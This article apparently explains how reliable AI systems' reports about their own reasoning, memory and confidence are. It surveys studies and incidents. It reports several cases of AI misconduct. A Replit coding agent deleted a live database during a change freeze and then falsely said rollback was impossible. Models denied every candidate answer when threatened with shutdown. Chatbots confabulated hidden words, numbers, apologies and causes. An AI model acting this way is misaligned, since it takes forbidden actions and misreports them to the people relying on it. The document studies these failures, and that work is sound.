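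On the harder science questions of GPQA Diamond, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together. The researchers measured how differently the accuracy of the probe and the reader changed during the reasoning, with 0 meaning that both rose at the same rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. The difference between the two benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 0.435 and 0.227.

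An early preference can change. On a question about Python, the probe first predicted an answer that fits version 2. When the reasoning reached the difference between versions 2 and 3, both the text and the probe's prediction moved to another option. Such reconsiderations and changes of direction were about twice as common per step in responses where the probe's confidence was not consistently high. They seem to indicate real uncertainty, although they did not reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's prediction.

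To find where a model commits to an answer, *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) cuts off the reasoning after each step and has the model complete an answer from there. This takes up to n + 1 runs for n steps of reasoning, so the paper also trains a probe to recognise the commitment point from the model's activations. Ordinary users cannot apply either method.

In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) used a simpler check that works with closed models. The models solved 100 school mathematics problems step by step, then answered them again immediately without explanation. Reasoning changed the answer in 54% of cases for GPT-5.2, 44% for DeepSeek-v3.2, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26% for Gemini 3 Flash.

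An unchanged answer suggests that the model didn't need the written steps, but the steps may still have affected the answer when they were present. The figures are also rough. GPT-5.2 got only 78% of these easy problems right, so the length limit or how the software extracted answers may have distorted the comparison.

### When a task requires written reasoning

Many researchers reply that a chain of thought deserves more trust when the model can't do the task without it. If a problem needs more consecutive steps than the model can perform before it writes the next word, it has to write down the intermediate results. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 studies, one by Emmons and colleagues and one by the evaluation group METR, which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. The GPQA results are consistent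 with this finding.

The argument is of little help with the Tartu question, which asks for a single remembered fact. A chain of thought about the founding year is more likely to resemble the one about the New World Order than the one about Python. The argument also concerns the reasoning as a whole, while a user who wants "the actual steps" may want to know which of them mattered.

Du and colleagues measured this directly. They cut a chain of thought before and after a step, had the model finish it 50 times from each point, and compared how often it reached its original answer:

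importance of a step = P(same answer, continuing after the step) − P(same answer, continuing before the step)

In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark, about the problem set-up, changed nothing. The second, about the coordinates of a point, led the model to find a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%. The wording of the remarks gives little indication of which one mattered.

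Steps that shifted the probability by more than 10 percentage points were rare, making up 1.8% of the steps written by Qwen3-1.7B with its thinking mode off and an even smaller share with it on. Almost every response to a competition problem contained at least one such step, while responses to easier problems contained fewer. This supports the claim that reasoning matters more on hard tasks.

Other models were poor at finding these steps from the text, even after being trained to do so. Among the 0.5% of steps that the trained models rated most important, 55% to 60% were consequential when the answer was wrong, but only 8% to 16% when it was right. An assistant that rereads its own chain of thought to pick out the decisive step faces much the same task, and will probably do no better unless it has some additional access to its earlier activations.

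A logically necessary step can still score zero on this measure, because the model would have written an equivalent step in every rerun. The experiments also used small models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

The same measure exposes a weakness of the hint test. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 moral dilemmas, with and without a cue. The share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the cue to 15% with it, because the cue usually settled the answer before the reasoning began. A model could therefore pass the hint test by mentioning the cue in a chain of thought that had no effect on the answer.

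### Whether the model can still read its earlier reasoning

A user who asks "how did you get that?" in a later message usually assumes that the model can look back at its reasoning. With older Claude models, the software removed earlier thinking from later turns. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 can use their earlier thinking if the developer's program sends it back with the conversation.

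The reasoning can still disappear. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, can't read the thinking of Claude Fable 5.1. If a product moves a conversation from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5, the software leaves out that thinking and gives no error, so Opus answers without it. This can happen automatically, for instance when another model takes over after a refusal.

OpenAI's models have changed in a similar way. A version of *Reasoning models* written for GPT-5.5 describes a conversation in which the questions and answers carry over to the next turn but the reasoning does not. OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models, documents a setting for GPT-5.6 and newer models that either includes the reasoning from earlier turns or limits the model to the current turn's reasoning.

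Users can rarely check what the model is reading. OpenAI gives developers only a summary of the reasoning. Anthropic hides the thinking text of Claude 5 and later models by default, but developers can request a summary. The model may therefore be able to read a chain of thought that the user can't see, or it may have lost one that the user assumes it still has.

If the reasoning is still in its context, the assistant can answer "how did you get that?" by reporting what the text contains, within any rules the company sets on disclosing it. It could say, for example, that in its reasoning it compared 1632 with 1802 and treated the later date as a reopening. That report would be grounded through text. If the reasoning is gone, the assistant has only the question and its answer to work from, so any account of the steps is a reconstruction. A standing instruction to give the steps in the same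 reply avoids this loss, because the chain of thought is still in the context when the model writes the explanation. Even then, the assistant has no record of how its network retrieved the year.

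## Experiments on reports of memory

The Tartu user also asked what the assistant remembers from earlier conversations. "Memory" can mean several things in an assistant, and the model has access to different information about each.

| What people call memory | Where it is | What the model can consult |
|---|---|---|
| Facts learned in training | The weights | No text and no record of the source |
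| The current conversation | The context window | The text itself, while the software still includes it |
| A choice held silently between turns | Nowhere, unless the model wrote it in hidden text that the software keeps | The hidden text, if there is any |
| Notes from earlier chats | The company's database | Notes that the software supplies or that the model retrieves |

A user can check a report about the current conversation by scrolling up. The other kinds need more care.

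### When the training data ends

A model's *training cutoff* is the date at which its training data ends. Unless the system prompt gives this date, the model has to rely on what it learned in training. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the cutoffs models report with the dates their providers give and with tests of what the models know. Claude Sonnet 4 gave April 2024 as its cutoff, but Anthropic's date was January 2025, and the tests placed the last drop in its knowledge at December 2024. Claude 3 Opus answered 2021, although Anthropic's date was August 2023. One likely reason these answers were too early is that people keep writing about a period for years afterwards, so a model sees relatively little text about the last months before its cutoff.

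Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested whether models can tell which individual facts they know. They used 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as inflation rates and share prices. In one prompt, a model had to choose the right value from three or four options. In another, it had to choose a value together with a claim to know or not know it. The accuracy in the second column excludes questions that a model could answer by repeating the previous month's figure. Guessing would score about 27%.

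| Model | Chose the right value | Claimed to know | Right when it claimed to know | Right when it denied knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |

The claims are somewhat informative, since every model did better on the facts it claimed to know. GPT-5's denials are much less informative. For example, it denied knowing Intel's closing price for January 2021 and then chose the correct answer, 55.51. Part of this gap may be harmless, because recognising a figure among four options is easier than recalling it, and a person might also say "I don't know" and then pick correctly.

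That doesn't explain Llama's errors in the other direction. Its accuracy fell to chance for facts dated after the second quarter of 2021, but it claimed to know facts dated as late as early 2023. For GPT-5, knowledge and claims both ended in the third quarter of 2024, which matches OpenAI's stated cutoff.

An instruction can also change a model's claims about what it knows without changing its knowledge. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as if it were the end of the month before the event, the share of answers in which it claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%.

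Providers' stated knowledge cutoffs are a better guide than the dates the model gives, but they aren't exact. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a model's knowledge can extend up to a few months past the stated cutoff. The release date is a firm upper limit, unless the provider later adds newer information through the system prompt.

### Thinking of a number

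If an assistant really holds a secret number in mind, its later answers should all fit that number. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*. Each conversation began with a user asking the model to think of an integer from 1 to 10 without saying it, and a reply from the model saying it had done so. The researchers then asked "Is the number you're thinking of 1?", and in separate copies of the conversation asked the same about 2, 3 and so on. They asked each question 200 times.

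If the model picked a number x before the question and answers honestly, it says yes to k only when x is k. Its probability of saying yes to k is therefore the probability that it picked k, and these must add up to 1:

P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to n) = P(x = 1) + P(x = 2) + … + P(x = n) = 1

The model doesn't have to pick every number equally often. Here is an invented example with the numbers 1 to 3:

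| Question | Holds one number, with a preference for 2 | Holds none, usually says no | Holds none, usually says yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it 1? | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Is it 2? | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Is it 3? | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Sum | 1 | 0.15 | 1.8 |

The next table gives the measured sums for the range 1 to 10. It leaves out a 17th model, o1-mini, because the published figure for it is negative, which is impossible.

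| Model | Sum of "yes" probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o (May and November 2024), GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, DeepSeek-V3 | 0 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.005 |
| o4-mini | 0.030 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.045 |
| o3-mini | 0.205 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.465 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.640 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.980 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.085 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.195 |

Seven models never said yes to any number, although the conversation showed them claiming to hold one. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models said no because they were judging how likely each guess was to be right, and any single guess out of ten is probably wrong. The other models' yes answers clustered on 7, which is also people's favourite number.

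A sum near 1 doesn't prove that a model holds a number. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a sum near 1 when choosing from ten numbers, but its sum was 2.18 with three numbers and 0.08 with 20. When the only choices were 1 and 2, it denied both every time.

Two other experiments in the same paper are harder to interpret. In one, GPT-4o was asked to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other objects, for instance by weight. It contradicted itself in 86.5% of games. But it still failed in 72.5% of games when the researchers named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings, so most of the contradictions probably came from poor comparisons rather than from having no object in mind.

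In the other experiment, the model had to think of four numbers and rearrange them through a series of steps, as in a magician's trick that always ends with two matching numbers. Without written reasoning, most models almost never produced the match, and the best, Llama 3.1 405B, did so in 26% of trials. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded every time and o3-mini in 96.7% of trials, because these models could write the numbers down in their reasoning. GPT-4.1 often declined on the grounds that nobody had given it any numbers. Huang and colleagues count this as an error, but it was arguably the most accurate reply.

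### Why an unwritten choice leaves no trace

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gave two open models ten options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was identical in every run, so each model was in the same state every time, and any choice made by then would have been the same in every run. When asked later, the models still named an option, and their answers were spread over all ten.

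The models kept to a secret choice when their context contained one. Given the line "Your secret choice for this game is index 8", they assigned that option about 99.9% of the probability.

This is consistent with the intervention experiments, in which Gemma stored an evaluation of its answer in its activations and used it a few tokens later. Software often keeps such activations in a cache to avoid recomputing them. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) points out that the weights and the text so far completely determine what the cache contains. It can contain an evaluation of "1632" because that evaluation follows from the text. A random choice enters only when the program samples a token, so a number that never became a token isn't stored anywhere. A model may have a standing preference for 7, but that preference would be the same in every identical conversation.

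Giving a false answer about a secret the model *has* written down is a different problem. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) had three models write their chosen object in a labelled field at every turn. Under neutral conditions, the models never denied all the candidates. When they were told they would be shut down if they lost, Qwen3 235B denied every candidate in 42% of games and Gemini 2.5 Flash in about 27%, even though the chosen object was recorded in their context.

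### Hangman and private notes

In Hangman, the host picks a secret word and shows only blanks, and the player guesses letters. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues proved in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) that a model that sees only the public conversation can't host the game properly. Suppose the board shows six blanks and the player guesses A. The host should say yes if the word is GALAXY and no if it is JUNGLE. But the public conversation is the same in both cases, so the model's probability of saying yes is also the same, and it can't be right for both words.

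The model can still avoid visibly contradicting itself by keeping its answers consistent with at least one word, even though no fixed word determines them.

To test real models, the researchers stopped each game after four turns and copied the conversation. In one copy they asked the model to reveal the word. In the others they asked whether the word was one of five candidates, all of which fitted the board and one of which was the revealed word, naming a candidate each time they asked. A model passed if it confirmed the revealed word and denied the rest. They also ran a medical version in which the model plays a patient with a secret condition. The table gives the range of pass rates across four open models, with 50 games for each combination.

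| What the model could consult | Hangman | Medical version |
|---|---|---|
| Only the public conversation | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| Notes from one of four existing memory systems | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| All its earlier reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| Private notes, rewritten after every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The existing memory systems mostly failed because their notes recorded the rules and the player's guesses, which were already public, but not the secret word. The private notes contained lines such as "Secret word: planet" and usually took up fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth of the number needed to keep all the reasoning.

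A place for notes helps only if the model uses it. When Qwen3 32B decided for itself when to update its notes, it scored 12% on Hangman, compared with 92% when the software made the update a fixed step. In the medical version, the same model did badly even with private notes, often giving the condition away in the conversation.

Baldelli and colleagues also tried one game each with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in November 2025. All three claimed or implied that they had a word, answered a guess, and admitted only when pressed that no word was written in the conversation. Gemini's reasoning summaries showed that it picked GALAXY in its first turn. When the player asked for an A, the summary gave the word as JUNGLE, and Gemini said there was no A.

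Gemini's confession was also inaccurate. It described checking each letter against all the words that fitted the board rather than one specific word, but the summary shows that it had used JUNGLE. A model can correctly report that it has no stored word and still confabulate about how it has been playing.

### Bulls and Cows in ChatGPT Voice

In the game Bulls and Cows, the secret is a five-digit number with no repeated digits. The host scores each guess by counting the correct digits in the right place (+) and in the wrong place (−). If the secret is 12345, the guess 12385 scores +4 and 45987 scores −2. There are only 27,216 possible secrets, so a computer can list those that still fit after every answer and catch the first contradiction.

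Kocakir and Ugurdag played five number-guessing games against ChatGPT Voice on 26 November 2026. Each time, ChatGPT said it had picked a number. A program chose every guess from the numbers that fitted all of ChatGPT's earlier answers. In all five games, ChatGPT gave an answer that left no number consistent with all its answers, at turn 4 at the earliest and turn 7 at the latest.

In one game, ChatGPT's first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number. When the program guessed 73685, ChatGPT scored it +2 instead of declaring a win. When asked for its number at the end of each game, ChatGPT named one in four of the five games, and each number contradicted at least four of the scores it had given. In the fifth game, it said it had forgotten.

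Five games played in Turkish on one account are a small sample, but simulations suggest that such contradictions are hard to avoid. With an honest host, the median count of possible secret numbers falls from 3,864 after the first guess to five after the fourth, so a host that has not chosen a number soon has few answers it can give without contradicting itself. A simulated host that took its earlier answers into account on 95% of turns still contradicted itself in 12% of games.

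Consistent answers don't prove that there was a number either. One simulated host never picked a number but always gave an answer that fitted its earlier ones. Its games averaged 5.92 guesses, as long as an honest host's. Another host without a number chose whichever answer kept the most possibilities open. It never contradicted itself, and its games averaged 8.37 guesses, 41% more. Players can't rule out this kind of cheating from the answers alone, so they need proof that the number existed before the first guess.

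### Commit, score, reveal

Kocakir and Ugurdag propose a procedure that provides this proof:

1. Before the game, a server picks a random number and a long random string, called a salt. It stores both where the model can't read them.
2. The server combines the two and computes their *hash*, a code that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The assistant shows the hash to the player.
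3. For each guess, a program on the server computes the score, and the assistant passes it on.
4. At the end, the server releases the number and the salt. The player's app computes the hash again and checks that it matches.

Without the salt, a player could hash all 27,216 numbers and look for the match. A matching hash at the end shows that nobody changed the number during the game, and the player can use the number to recheck every score. Kocakir and Ugurdag did not test the procedure with an assistant, but its guarantee depends on the server and the hash, not on the model's honesty or skill.

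A simpler solution is to put the number in a system message hidden from the player, where the model can read it. But the model may still reveal the number or score guesses wrongly, and the player has no proof. If the product has no hidden storage, Kocakir and Ugurdag recommend that the assistant say so before the game starts and offer to be the one who guesses.

### What products save between chats

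When users ask what an assistant remembers about them, they usually mean notes from earlier chats. According to OpenAI's 2026 announcement *Dreaming*, the 2024 version of ChatGPT's memory wrote notes only during a chat and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore. Since 2025, a background process has also compiled information from past chats. The 2026 version can update a note about a planned trip to say that the trip has happened, and users can review a summary of what it has stored.

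OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* says that ChatGPT doesn't remember every detail from past chats. OpenAI also says that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it.

Claude can search a user's past chats. When Willison examined the first version of this feature, Claude had one tool for searching conversations and another for fetching recent ones. Anthropic says the search appears in the current chat as a tool call, so the user can see that it took place. Claude does not search incognito chats, which the product doesn't save to the user's history. Claude can also save notes. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says that Claude tells users when it can't save something, such as a government ID number.

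A model that writes "I'll remember that" may not have saved anything. In some products, saving requires a separate tool call, which the model may fail to make, as Qwen3 32B often did in Hangman. In others, a background process decides later what to keep, so the model cannot know the result when it replies.

A model can produce a false memory in the same way that ChatGPT Voice produced the numbers it named at the end of its games. A question such as "what did we decide about Estonia?" implies that there was a decision, and a model without a record of one can still write a plausible answer. The model can also wrongly deny that there was a decision if the product hasn't retrieved the relevant note.

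An assistant can avoid these errors by reporting what is in the record instead of describing its memory. The Tartu assistant could write "I searched your past chats for Estonia and found nothing" if it ran the search, or "none of the saved notes I can see mentions Estonia" if it didn't. The user can check either statement against the tool call or the product's memory page. If the assistant finds something, it can quote the note or name the chat so that the user can open it. The note may be a later summary, though, rather than the user's original words.

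## Cases from deployed assistants and studies of people who rely on them

Researchers who test self-reports usually know what a correct report would be, but people who use an assistant at work often have to decide whether to act on what it tells them without that knowledge. Public incidents show what can happen when people believe a false report, and experiments measure how well readers can tell reliable answers from unreliable ones.

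### A deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's coding agent, which could run commands as well as write code. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze meant to prevent any changes.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run commands without authorisation and had panicked when its queries came back empty. It also told him that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, would not work, but the rollback succeeded. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's post of 19 July, which says the agent called a rollback "impossible in this case" and claimed to have destroyed every version of the database.

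The agent may have had good grounds for its account of the commands, because a record of them could still have been in its context, but its claim about the rollback was wrong. Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack (2025), said that a rollback includes "any database changes". The same passage refers to the "development environment", so a reader might have wondered whether it covered a live database, but trying the rollback showed that it did.

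The agent's remark about panic is harder to check and probably a confabulation. People often explain rash actions that way, so the agent was likely to give that explanation whatever happened inside the network. Lemkin also had the agent rate the severity of its actions on a 100-point scale, but he could learn little from the rating that he didn't already know from the missing data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded with changes to the product: automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollbacks, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not edit the code. These measures limit the damage even if the agent keeps describing its actions inaccurately. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's statement about the database.

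Challenging a statement is different from demanding a confession, though. In *Do not yell at the language model*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke notes that Lemkin had the agent write an apology to Replit's support staff, and infers that Lemkin kept pressing it until it admitted to making things up. Goedecke argues that such messages make further mistakes more likely, because the model continues a conversation in which it has been incompetent. He doesn't test this claim. But insisting on a confession makes one likely whether or not it is true, so checking the database is a better use of the user's time.

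### Grok's explanations for its suspension

On 11 August 2025, Elon Musk's social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. Users asked Grok why, and Gizmodo (2025) found at least three contradictory answers. NBC News reported in *xAI's Grok offers political explanations for why it was pulled offline* that Grok's explanations included its statements about genocide in Gaza, its statements about homicide rates by race, and an automatic response to users flagging wrong answers.

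X decided to suspend Grok, so Grok could have known the reason only from a text that reported it. Some news outlets still treated an answer from Grok as informative. Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s Chatbot Grok Says It Was Suspended* put the Gaza explanation in its headline.

One reply shows how a guess can come to look like evidence. The Hill's *Grok account briefly suspended on X* (2025) quotes Grok as writing that the reason for the suspension "remains unclear" because neither company had made a statement. Grok should have stopped there, but it added that "Grok itself" had blamed the Gaza comments in posts that no longer existed. This second explanation relied on Grok's own earlier answer, which had no known source. Quoting a record therefore helps only if the record has a better basis than the model's own guesses.

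In May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations and told users that xAI had instructed it to address the subject. This explanation could have been grounded, because a model can read instructions in its system prompt, but users could not see the prompt to check.

In July, after Grok posted antisemitic comments, xAI investigated and blamed an update to software that runs upstream of the chatbot. The model could not have discovered that by examining its own activations. xAI published its finding on Grok's account, where the chatbot's replies also appear, so readers can easily confuse the company's statements with the chatbot's.

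### Apologies on request

The confusion recurred in January 2026, when a user asked Grok to write "a heartfelt apology note" about a sexualised image of two young girls. Grok had generated the image at another user's request and posted it on X a few days earlier. Its note expressed deep regret and said xAI was reviewing the matter. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) points out that Grok also wrote "a defiant non-apology" for users who asked for one.

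The tone of these Grok posts depended on what the user had told it to write, so neither is evidence of remorse or of what xAI intended. Yet CBS News' *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors* called one of the posts an admission and said that Grok had "independently taken some responsibility". When CBS asked xAI itself for comment, the reply was "Legacy Media Lies".

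*Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, a commentary in the newsletter The Present Age, collects similar headlines from Reuters, CNBC and Newsweek. It objects that "Grok says" leads readers to believe somebody at xAI has identified the problem and is fixing it. The commentary also argues that a chatbot cannot apologise because it isn't sentient, but the criticism of the headlines doesn't depend on this. Even a perfect report of a model's own activations would not show whether xAI's staff were repairing the safeguards.

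Other apologies concern events that never happened. The blog AI Weirdness describes a new conversation in which the blogger told ChatGPT that it had recommended hiring a giraffe as chief executive, and that the giraffe had made no decisions and was eating the trees in the courtyard. ChatGPT apologised and explained that it had relied "too heavily on superficial traits". It also apologised for advising someone to trade a cow for three beans, and said it might have had a "subconscious bias" toward stories in which bad deals turn out well.

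These prompts are jokes, and a person might also have played along, so the blogger tried an ordinary complaint, that ChatGPT had told him or her to plant radishes too late in the season. ChatGPT had given no such advice, but it apologised, said it had used timing better suited to tomatoes or beans, and promised to tailor its advice to radishes in future. That promise could affect later conversations only if the product saved a note.

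The radish example resembles a control trial in the concept-injection experiments, because the blogger knew there was nothing to report. ChatGPT still supplied a cause that any gardener would find believable. Someone who only half remembered an earlier chat could easily take the apology as confirmation that ChatGPT had given the advice.

### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

A single case can show that a failure is possible. The successful rollback, for instance, shows that a coding agent does not always know whether a user can undo its actions. Estimating how often such failures happen requires knowing how many times they could have happened, and none of these reports includes that number.

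Suppose people publish 20 false statements by agents about data recovery. The failure rate would be at least 2% if users had asked about recovery 1,000 times, but at least 0.002% if they had asked a million times. An unknown number of other false statements might have gone unnoticed. People are also much more likely to post a false report than a correct one, and AI Weirdness doesn't report how many invented complaints ChatGPT rejected.

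The incidents also come from particular products at particular times. Replit was changing its service within days, and the public account of what its agent wrote comes largely from Lemkin's posts and screenshots. To measure a rate, researchers must choose conversations before knowing how they will turn out, as they did with the 50 games of Hangman for each model and set-up.

### How well readers judge an answer

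In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave 301 native English speakers in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation for every question. The participants estimated the probability that each answer was right without seeing any of the model's internal figures.

GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers measured the model's own confidence by the token probability of the chosen option for MMLU and by P(True) for trivia. In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' default explanations. The table compares how well the models' confidence and the readers' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones.

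| Model and question type | Answers that were right | AUROC of model confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 63% | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The readers did only slightly better than chance. They were also too trusting on average. For GPT-3.5, their expected calibration error was about 0.29, mostly because their estimates were too high. Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better calibrated on it than the others.

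Some of this overestimation may come from the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many answers in which the models had low confidence, so the models probably made more mistakes than they would on an ordinary selection. Someone who reasonably expected a chatbot to be right most of the time would have overestimated its accuracy here. The selection may also have helped the models' confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones, by giving the scores a wider range. But the selection doesn't explain why readers could barely tell which answers were right.

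Steyvers and colleagues suspect that models contribute to the problem because, after giving an answer, they are most likely to continue with text that supports it. Training on human preferences may add to this, since people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations.

### What uncertain wording does

In the second experiment, another 179 participants read explanations that began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" that the answer was right. The explanations also came in three lengths. The shortest gave only the phrase and the answer, with a median of nine words. The longest had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. Each question appeared about equally often in all nine combinations of confidence level and length, but each participant saw it only once.

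Readers gave the lowest estimates after "not sure", higher ones after "somewhat sure", and the highest after "sure". This held for all three models, with Bayes factors above 100 (above 10 is strong evidence of a difference).

The researchers assigned the wording in this experiment, so it had no connection to the model's confidence. Readers responded to it anyway because they could not tell which phrases reflected real uncertainty. UC Irvine's own summary (2025) describes the wording as linked to the model's internal confidence, but the researchers made that link only in their later analysis.

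Telling a model to sound unsure could also lead it to give false reasons for doubt. On one question, GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity as what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together. When told to express doubt, it wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

Longer explanations also raised readers' confidence but did not improve their judgments. The average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare phrases, and the analysis favoured no difference between them. A standing instruction that demands "the actual steps you took" makes every reply longer, so the steps may increase the user's trust even if they are confabulated. However, the experiment tested explanations of why an answer was right, not reports of steps.

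To estimate what would happen if the wording did match the model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues applied a rule to the ratings they had already collected. For an answer with model confidence p, the rule picks one of the three phrases, using two thresholds:

- "not sure" if p ≤ θ₁
- "somewhat sure" if θ₁ < p ≤ θ₂
- "sure" if p > θ₂

For example, if the thresholds were 0.4 and 0.8, an answer with a confidence of 0.46 would get "somewhat sure". The researchers then kept only the ratings from participants who had happened to see the phrase the rule picked. In this subset, participants' estimates were much better calibrated than with the default explanations and better separated right answers from wrong ones, but were still generally less well calibrated than the model's own confidence.

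This is encouraging, but nobody in the experiment used an assistant that consistently matched its wording to its confidence, so we don't know how people would adjust to one over time. The researchers also took the confidence figure from the network's probabilities and put it into words in a separate step, whereas an assistant following a standing instruction usually has to produce the phrase or percentage itself. If it writes "95%" after nearly every answer, as many of the smaller models did, readers learn no more than if it always wrote "I am sure".

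The study tested phrases, not percentages. Some users may take a number more literally than a phrase because it looks more precise. Others may learn to ignore a number that hardly changes.

### From a false report to a bad decision

On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose an answer after reading the model's, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right in 39% of those cases. Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not improve these choices. It helped people recognise doubtful answers, but most people didn't know enough to find a better one.

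A warning is more useful to someone who can check the answer. The participants answering trivia questions were told not to look anything up, but the Tartu user who reads "I am not sure about 1632" can look up the year. An unfounded "I am sure" may discourage the user from doing so.

The harm from a false self-report thus depends on what the user does with it:

expected loss = P(report is false) × P(user acts on it, if false) × cost of acting on it

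The cases and experiments provide evidence about different factors in this product. The Replit incident shows that the first factor isn't zero and suggests how large the third can be. Readers' responses to assigned wording suggest that the second can be high when a report concerns something they can't judge for themselves. For the giraffe apology, the second factor was zero because the blogger knew the story was invented.

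A false report can harm people by making them too cautious as well as too trusting. If Lemkin had believed the agent's account of its own actions and accepted that the rollback was impossible, he might have rebuilt the database by hand or given up on it. He would have lost the data even though the saved version was still there.

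## Experiments that train models to report more accurately

Ordinary training does little to make a model's stated confidence accurate, because it adds no penalty for writing 95% when the answer is wrong. Several research groups have therefore trained models with a score that depends on both the answer and the report.

### Why the Brier score rewards an honest figure

Suppose an answer is right with probability p and the model states a confidence of c. The Brier loss is (1 − c)² if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong, so the expected loss is:

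L(c) = p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

Multiplying out and regrouping gives:

L(c) = c² − 2pc + p = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on c, and the squared term is zero only when c = p. The model therefore minimises its expected loss by stating the true probability. With p = 0.667, the arithmetic goes like this:

| Stated confidence | Loss if right | Loss if wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
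| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 66.7% | 0.111 | 0.445 | 0.222 |
| 95% | 0.003 | 0.903 | 0.302 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.333 |

A score with this property is a *proper scoring rule*. The plain distance between confidence and result lacks this property. A model that is right 66.7% of the time would have an average loss of 0.444 if it reported 66.7% confidence and only 0.333 if it reported 100%, so training would teach it to exaggerate its confidence.

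For a single question, p is slightly odd, since the University of Tartu either was or wasn't founded in 1632. In practice, the model learns how often it is right on questions that look alike to it. If all history questions look alike to it, the best it can do is state its average accuracy on history.

### Training the confidence token

A language model writes its confidence as a token, so the Brier score needs some adapting. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, take the probability qᵢ that the network gives to each figure i from 0 to 100 and average the Brier loss over all of them:

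loss = Σᵢ qᵢ (y − i/100)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected loss is lowest when all the probability goes to the figure nearest p, which is 67% in the example. The method requires an answer key but no target confidence for each question.

The researchers trained three models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which usually require several steps of reasoning. They then tested the models on new HotpotQA questions and on four question sets not used in training, including trivia and school mathematics. The table gives calibration error (ECE) and discrimination (AUROC) before and after training. The last two columns are averages over the four other sets.

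| Model | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, unfamiliar sets | AUROC, unfamiliar sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.226 → 0.125 | 0.568 → 0.658 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.315 → 0.254 | 0.598 → 0.678 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.380 → 0.210 | 0.522 → 0.654 |

Qwen remained badly calibrated even on the kind of question it was trained on. The proof shows where the loss is lowest, but it doesn't guarantee that training will reach that point.

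The effect carried over to other wording. When asked for "high", "medium" or "low" instead of a percentage, the trained Llama model had an average AUROC of 0.651 across all five sets, compared with 0.572 for the original model.

### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, often with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier loss from this reward:

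reward = y − (c − y)²

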